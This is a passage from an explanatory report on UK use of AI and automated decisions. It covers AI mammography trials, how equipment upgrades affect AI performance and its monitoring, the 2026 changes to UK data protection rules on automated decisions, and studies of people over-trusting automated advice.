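The 11 cancers they found were in addition to 106 from routine screening, an increase of about 10%, or one more cancer per 1,000 women. Another 44 women had further tests and did not have cancer, which is about the same proportion of false alarms as in the service's routine recalls. Seven of the extra cancers were invasive, and four were pre-invasive cancers, which do not always become dangerous. The UK National Screening Committee's *The use of AI for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening* had raised the concern that AI may find changes that would never have harmed the woman.

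The trial also simulated replacing the second reader with Mia whenever Mia and the first reader agreed that a woman did not need recalling. Combined with the extra reviews, this would have kept the recall rate almost level and cut the number of human readings by up to 31%. A simulation cannot show whether first readers would become more or less careful if they knew that no second person would look.

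GEMINI avoided the earlier problem with equipment because the hospital paused changes to the mammography machines, which a screening service cannot do indefinitely. Mia's manufacturer had advised recalibrating it before the trial, but the researchers lacked the time and approvals, so they used thresholds from the earlier data. Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in the first study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the increase could be ordinary variation or the result of a software change between the two studies.

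A simpler fault, an old coding error in the hospital's IT, limited the trial more. It ended a mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women (29.1%) never reached Mia. Those women still had normal double reading, and the service found cancer among them at the same rate as among the others. But they missed the extra check, which might have found four or five more cancers at the rate seen in the trial.

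Mia worked properly on the images it received, so this was not drift, and no measure of the AI's accuracy would have revealed it. Comparing the number of women screened each day with the number of AI results would have exposed the problem.

Evidence from other countries is also fairly encouraging. De Vries and colleagues cite a Danish programme in which AI cut recalls by a fifth and reading workload by a third while finding more cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million screens and found that cancer detection and recalls were on average almost the same with AI as with double reading. The typical benefit may therefore be less work for readers rather than more cancers found.

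### Why missed cancers take longer to notice

Suppose a service screens 2,000 women a month, and 16 of them have a cancer that an expert could see. If a software upgrade raises the AI's recall rate from 10% to 30%, the number of women it flags goes from 200 to 600, and staff would notice within days. If the upgrade instead cuts the AI's sensitivity from 90% to 75%, it flags 12 of the 16 cancers that month instead of 14, a difference that could easily be chance.

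The service may take a long time to learn about cancers the AI has missed. If a human reader spots one, a biopsy can confirm it within weeks, but otherwise it may be found only when the woman notices a lump or attends her next screening three years later.

Replacing human readers makes this worse because they are the quickest check on what the AI misses. A benefit office has the same selective labels problem when it investigates only the claims its model flags. A hospital could avoid the problem by still having two people read a random sample of images.

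A falling recall rate deserves as much attention as a rising one. A change in the images could lower the AI system's scores for all women, including those with cancer, and a service might welcome the sudden drop in recalls. The guidance for human readers already advises services with recall rates below 2% to check whether they are missing cancers.

Small groups of women are even harder to monitor. Kelly and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage by ethnicity, deprivation or breast density in the past images, but the images included only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity. They estimate that a reliable test of each group needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 screens.

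### An audit of 498 machines

Breast screening equipment varies across the UK. For *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected technical data from 498 machines, which they say is most of those in the national screening programme, between January 2023 and February 2024. There were seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use, for a total of 36 combinations of model and version. Hospitals also made their own choices of contrast, sharpness and X-ray dose. The dose on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard level.

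The researchers also tracked 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024 and found two to six software versions in use at any one time. One version lasted ten years, while others lasted only one or two. Manufacturers do not always fully document what has changed, and a hospital sometimes cannot reverse an upgrade that harms the AI's performance.

Mackenzie and colleagues did not test any AI on these machines, so the audit shows how often images might differ and not how often an AI system would go wrong. Many upgrades probably make no difference. (They also describe the Aberdeen jump as fourfold and link it to version 1.10 of Hologic's software. The Aberdeen researchers themselves recorded a threefold rise after version 1.8.)

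Radiologists' performance is a poor guide to which equipment upgrades will affect AI. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) reports that higher X-ray exposure made a group of AI models wrongly flag more healthy women but had no clear effect on radiologists. Pressing the breast harder affected the radiologists but not the AI.

The difficulty arises partly because AI companies train their systems on images that the machine has already processed to suit the human eye. Mackenzie and colleagues argue for using unprocessed images, because they contain more information and change less between software versions. Hospitals seldom keep unprocessed images, so companies have few to train on.

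### What device law and the screening programme require

UK law treats software for diagnosing disease as a medical device. Before selling it, the manufacturer must show that it is safe and works as intended, including with the equipment it is meant for. Since 16 June 2025, rules in Great Britain have also set detailed duties for monitoring devices after sale (post-market surveillance). The manufacturer must have a plan for collecting evidence on how the device performs in use, look for worsening trends and act on what it finds. It generally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the MHRA. Northern Ireland follows EU rules.

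These duties would help if an AI system missed cancers and somebody found out, but they are a weaker safeguard against a jump in recalls. An unnecessary recall is distressing but does not usually cause serious injury, so even thousands might not count as a serious incident, though the duty to look for trends could cover them. The law does not set a recall rate at which a hospital must stop using an AI reader.

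In Aberdeen, the upgrade came from the maker of the mammography machines, and the AI company had changed nothing. It can monitor its product properly only if hospitals tell it about such upgrades and share their results. Mackenzie and colleagues conclude that AI suppliers, equipment manufacturers, screening units and hospital physicists all have to manage the risk.

When a company updates its AI, it has to reassess the device, and to notify the body that certified it if the change is substantial. Even an update that improves the AI overall can make it miss some cancers it used to flag. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of one product on 117,709 Norwegian screens. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. But 11 screen-detected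 cancers and 24 interval cancers lost their top score, while 23 other interval cancers gained it. A hospital that checked only the averages would not see that some cancers had lost their top score.

Kelly and colleagues want regulators to use predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance what it may change and how it will test each change. These plans would suit threshold resets, which may be needed within weeks. The manufacturer would have to state in the plan what evidence justifies a reset. Otherwise, it could keep adjusting the threshold to hide a decline in accuracy.

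The screening programme has so far controlled AI mainly by keeping it out of routine use. In its 2021 *Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI*, Public Health England restricted AI to research and told services to seek approval for their projects. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises governments on screening, later concluded that the evidence was not good enough to recommend AI for reading mammograms.

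That position replaced *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), which favoured periodic, tested updates over software that learns continuously, because continuous updates could cause drift. The guidance would have allowed routine upgrades without fresh approval if they did not fundamentally alter the test's performance. But a hospital may not know whether an upgrade has altered performance that much until it has tested it.

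Human readers compare their recall and cancer detection rates with their colleagues' at least once a year. A reader's habits usually change gradually and affect only that person's readings, but an upgrade can change an AI system's results overnight for every woman screened on a machine, so yearly checks would be far too slow for AI. A service using AI would need to track recall rates for each machine at least weekly, and to test the system on the same set of images before and after every upgrade.

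### The EDITH trial

The NHS is now testing AI in a trial called EDITH, where it can affect the care of far more women. In November 2026, NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced that recruitment had begun in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites. Nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years, and any of them can opt out.

Part of the motive is a staff shortage. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* quotes the president of the Royal College of Radiologists as saying that more than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030. He saw real potential in the trial but warned that it would not be a quick fix.

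According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three methods:

- Two people read the images, as now.
- One person reads them first, and the AI then acts as the second reader.
- The AI reads them first, and the number of human readers depends on its score. One person reads the low-risk images and two read the rest, and any with a very high score also go to arbitration.

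In the third group, an upgrade that lowered scores would be more dangerous than one that raised them, because some women would lose their second human reader, though every image would still get at least one. Higher scores would mainly create more work.

The trial will count AI as successful on recalls if it adds no more than two per 1,000 women, and on cancer detection if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000. Each site will use one AI product for all its AI-assisted readings. Since the three methods share the same machines, researchers should be able to see whether an upgrade changes the AI groups' results but not the ordinary group's.

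Each site starts with a set-up period in which two people read the images as usual and the AI reads them too. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says the experts may take the AI's result into account when deciding whether to recall a woman, so this is not a silent trial. The set-up period should still reveal a badly set threshold before any woman's images go to fewer than two human readers.

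EDITH is also meant to produce a method of post-market surveillance for a national rollout, which the programme would need before using AI routinely. NHS England puts screenings at about 2.1 million a year, so each percentage point added to the recall rate would mean calling back about 21,000 more women a year. The first main results will come before researchers know how many interval cancers each method missed. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, and the final analysis requires either a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up, so it is unlikely before late 2031.

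## Human review of automated decisions: what UK law requires and what studies find

DWP and HMRC have answered criticism of their software by pointing out that staff make the final decisions. This matters because data protection law's special rules on automated decisions apply only when no human has a meaningful part in them. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have had much more freedom to leave humans out of decisions, provided they tell the person affected and offer a way to challenge the result.

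The experimental evidence on human review is mixed. Doctors, recruiters and bank staff often accept wrong advice from software. They do better when they form their own view first, know things the software does not, and can overrule it with few consequences for themselves. Most of the experiments used invented cases, so the exact figures may not hold in a benefit office or a bank.

### How the law changed in February 2026

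Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, used to prohibit solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with three exceptions. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, an organisation could make such a decision if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if the law required or authorised it, or if the person consented.

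Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles.

| | Old Article 22 | New Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions using ordinary personal data | Illegal without a contract, legal authority or consent | Legal on any of the usual grounds except "recognised legitimate interests" |
| Decisions using sensitive data | Explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority |
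| Rights afterwards | To obtain human intervention, comment and contest | The same, plus information about the particular decision |

A company can now rely on its own legitimate interests, if the person's interests do not outweigh them. It cannot rely on "recognised" legitimate interests, a list of pre-approved purposes that includes preventing crime, so a bank that freezes accounts with no human involvement needs another legal ground.

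Sensitive data, which the law calls special category data, includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. The restriction applies even if a decision relies only partly on such data, so it covers most decisions about medical treatment. It is stricter than the new general rule but similar to the old one. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* reports the ICO's view that even an uncertain guess about someone's health can count as sensitive data. A lender whose credit model inferred illness from pharmacy payments might therefore need explicit consent.

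*The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations* (2026) brought the new articles into force on 5 February 2026. The old law still applies to earlier decisions, so Article 22 would govern any solely automated decisions in the Child Benefit suspensions of 2025.

Ministers can make regulations declaring that a type of decision does or does not have meaningful human involvement, or a significant effect. They can also add to the safeguards, but cannot amend the article that contains them. Parliament must approve these regulations.

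Police forces follow similar rules, but they can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a human promptly reconsiders the decision. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker, because the restrictions do not apply if a human merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider how far a decision depends on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health or finances.

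Under the ICO's draft guidance, the reviewer should examine each case before the decision takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. Designing the software or entering the data does not count as human involvement under the guidance.

Spot checks do not satisfy the legal test either, because the unchecked decisions remain solely automated. An organisation may still need spot checks for monitoring.

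Shoosmiths cite an Austrian court ruling that considered similar factors. The court gave weight to training advisers in independent assessment, routinely scrutinising the results, keeping records and discussing the outcome with the person. UK courts do not have to follow the ruling, but it shows the kind of evidence an organisation might need.

### A loan refusal and a benefit flag

Suppose Priya applies for a loan online and a model refuses her within seconds. The ICO gives automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a significant decision, so the new articles apply. The lender must tell her about the decision and how to challenge it, and a general privacy notice is not enough. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), she might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified.

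Priya can then point out that a missed payment on her record belongs to someone else. A qualified person with access to the original data and the power to change the decision must review the refusal, though the lender may still refuse the loan. The lender normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

The ICO calls this review, which follows a solely automated decision, "human intervention". It uses "human involvement" for a person's part in a decision before it takes effect, which can keep the decision outside the rules. A lender cannot avoid the rules by promising to review refusals when customers complain, because that review comes after the decision.

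Now suppose software flags Tom's benefit claim. Whether the rules apply depends on what happens next.

| What happens after the flag | Do the new articles apply? |
|---|---|
| The software ends his award | Yes |
| An official approves every flagged termination without reading the evidence | Probably |
| The software suspends his payments for weeks, and an official looks later | Probably |
| His payments continue while an official examines his evidence and decides | Probably not |

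In the last row, an official makes the decision about Tom's money, but software selected him, and not his neighbour, for investigation. The ICO defines a decision broadly enough to include this selection. Its *What is ADM* treats software that triages patients by predicted risk as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved, and choosing claims to investigate is a kind of triage.

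However, the choice must also have a significant effect. A request for bank statements may not be significant, but losing several weeks' income almost certainly is, and the ICO accepts that an automatic freeze on a bank account can be significant. A fraud model could therefore send many more checks to one group without triggering the safeguards, because the effect on each person is too small. This is the main gap for tools that only choose whom to investigate, and the people they select may have no right under these articles to know that software selected them.

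Systems that apply fixed rules create a second gap, because the ICO's draft treats them as carrying out a human decision. HMRC could argue that its travel-data match was such a rule, while a parent could reply that the match evaluated where she lived. The Act does not distinguish between rules and models in this way, so a court might not accept the distinction.

A score can also largely determine a decision that a human formally makes. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling does not bind UK courts, but they can take it into account. If they adopted the same reasoning, more scores and flags would fall under the rules on automated decisions.

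Other parts of data protection law cover some of the gap. People can object when a public body processes their data for a public task, or a company does so for its legitimate interests. The organisation must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Shoosmiths argue that this gives people an indirect route to human review, because somebody has to consider the objection. But the reviewer may examine only the general practice, not the individual's case.

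### Unfinished guidance and enforcement

The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and closed the consultation on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* expected a final version in the summer. The ICO's list of planned guidance, *Technology*, later gave the date as winter 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the old version is still available but explains the old law.

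Since 12 May the regulator has also had a duty to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq expects the code to take effect in 2027. Courts will have to take it into account where relevant, which gives it more force than ordinary guidance.

The maximum fine for breaking the rules is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement depends largely on whether the regulator investigates. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics had accused the regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints and were threatening legal action. That month, organisations also came under a new legal duty to handle data protection complaints. The duty may help someone like Priya, but not a person who does not know that software made the decision.

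### The public register of algorithms

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets the rules for the government's public register of algorithmic tools. It applies even if a human makes the decision, so it covers some tools that data protection law's rules on automated decisions leave out. Each record describes the tool's purpose, owner, data and risks, and the part humans play.

The register had more than 100 entries by November 2025, but nobody can tell what share of government tools that is without knowing how many exist. Councils and police forces can publish records but do not have to, and the standard does not apply to private lenders.

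Departments can leave details out of a record if they might help criminals, as DWP did for the Universal Credit advances model. A record describes a tool in general, so claimants cannot use it to find out whether the tool flagged them, and it does not log errors as they happen. Records can also go out of date. One written during HMRC's Child Benefit pilot would no longer have been accurate after HMRC changed its checks.

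A private member's bill in the House of Lords would have gone further by making public bodies publish a risk assessment before using a system, keep automatic logs, and ensure that the final decision-maker could challenge the output. Shoosmiths judged in January 2026 that the bill was unlikely to become law without government support.

### Equality law and judicial review

Equality law applies whether or not a human makes the final decision. Under the Equality Act 2010, a policy can be indirect discrimination if it puts people of a particular age, sex, race or other protected group at a disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

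Public bodies must also consider equality when they design and use a system. In the Bridges case in 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not properly checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that it was. Officers looked at each match before acting, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software.

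Judicial review lets a court decide whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. It can be used to challenge fixed rules that data protection law may not cover. In the 2020 Johnson case, four working mothers challenged the way Universal Credit counted their wages. If a payday moved because of a weekend, the system could count two months' pay in one month and none in the next. The Court of Appeal found it irrational for DWP not to have fixed this. Human review of each calculation would not have helped, because the officials would have applied the same rule.

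Judicial review has practical limits, however. Claimants must act promptly, normally within three months, and usually need a lawyer. A court also tends to send an unlawful decision back to the public body instead of making a new one.

### How often people accept wrong advice

In a government survey that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI reported checking automated outputs and 2% reported no oversight. A survey of managers cannot measure how many errors these checks catch, but experiments can, because the researchers know which advice is wrong.

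Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a grade supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of those grades wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
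| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got only 46% of the images right when the advice was wrong. That figure is imprecise because the group had only five radiologists. The task was also harder than deciding whether to recall a woman, because the radiologists had to choose the exact grade.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a more recent trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, tested whether training solves the problem. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice throughout, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning and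 the second 73%. Being free to ignore the advice did not fully protect the doctors from its errors.

Reviewers can also pass on an AI system's discrimination. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. Participants followed both equally often. In interviews afterwards, they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to overrule the AI.

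Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an American experiment in which 528 people chose between job applicants. Without AI advice, they selected equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, its advice led them to choose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

Some of this may be deference to advice in general rather than to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, in which people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. But software can give the same bad advice in thousands of cases, which a human adviser rarely does.

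### Why explanations may not help

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations helped 457 American clinicians spot an AI model's mistakes. The clinicians diagnosed the cause of breathing failure with 73% accuracy without AI advice. Advice from a deliberately biased model cut this to 62%. Adding images that showed which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on raised it only to 64%, an improvement that chance could explain.

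Consumers face the same difficulty when they try to challenge a refusal. The FCA's research note *Credit Where Credit Is Due* describes an online experiment in which consumers looked for errors in lending decisions made with an algorithm's help. The type of explanation they received affected how well they did, but the effect varied with the type of error, in ways the researchers had not expected. A lender could therefore give an applicant a clear and accurate explanation that still doesn't help them see what went wrong. Testing explanations on customers, using decisions with known errors, would show which ones work.

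### When human review works

People sometimes catch serious faults. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had evidence beyond the score, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. They could also overrule most scores themselves, but needed a supervisor to overrule the highest ones. The study is particularly useful evidence for public services because it looked at real decisions.

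*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the human was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was. Independent information helps to explain this pattern, since a reviewer who sees only the data the software used may have little to add.

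The order in which reviewers judge a case and see the AI's advice also matters. In Aberdeen's GEMINI trial, where staff read each mammogram before anyone saw the AI's result, senior readers did not simply defer to its flags. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the same idea with 199 online participants in *To Trust or to Think*. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer may find them hard to keep in place.

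Even with extra time, reviewers sometimes accept wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice made them abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger. A benefit officer who has to read documents or phone a claimant probably needs extra time more than an expert looking at a single image.

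Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without creating extra work for themselves. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions. Amigo's agents had a stronger reason to agree, because approving loans raised their pay. The ICO's criteria include authority and training, but not how long a reviewer has for each case or whether disagreeing affects their pay.

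Human review may become less effective as staff lose practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies in Poland before and after hospitals introduced AI. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall, but the result is a concern for hospitals that rely on staff to notice when the AI fails.

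The ICO advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions after a challenge. A high rate is a useful warning, but a low one is hard to interpret. If reviewers overturn 20 of 1,000 refusals, the software may have made 20 mistakes, all of which they caught, or 200, of which they caught one in ten. Adding invented cases with known errors to the queue would show which is closer to the truth.

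### Arguments over the looser rules

The government described the new law as a "more permissive framework" for solely automated decisions, as quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. The ICO lists faster decisions and more consistent application of rules among the benefits. A quick approval matters a lot to someone who needs money that day, and few people would want an official to study every routine application.

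The old law also encouraged token review. Shoosmiths point out that organisations had a reason to add a human reviewer so that the prohibition would not apply. If that person approved almost everything, the public gained little protection and lost the right to challenge a solely automated decision. An organisation can now say openly that software makes the decisions and assign its reviewers to those that people dispute.

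Critics told Parliament that the reform removed people's right not to have a computer make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data was involved. They also saw it as a missed chance to strengthen the safeguards, and objected to ministers' power to redefine the main terms. In a government survey, 91% of UK adults also had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

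The critics' best argument is that the new safeguards depend on people using them. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 5% of them ask for a review. Even perfect reviewers would correct only 50 mistakes. If officials had checked every refusal beforehand and caught just one mistake in five, they would have corrected 200. The new system would do better only if more than a fifth of those wrongly refused asked for a review. The Child Benefit and Housing Benefit checks suggest that many would not, since some people did not reply even when their payments were at stake.

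Checking every refusal costs more, and the money might do more good spent on testing the software. But the Act does not require organisations that save money on reviewers to spend it on testing. Shoosmiths suggest that the duty to explain each decision clearly may discourage full automation, because an organisation that cannot explain its model's refusals will struggle to comply.
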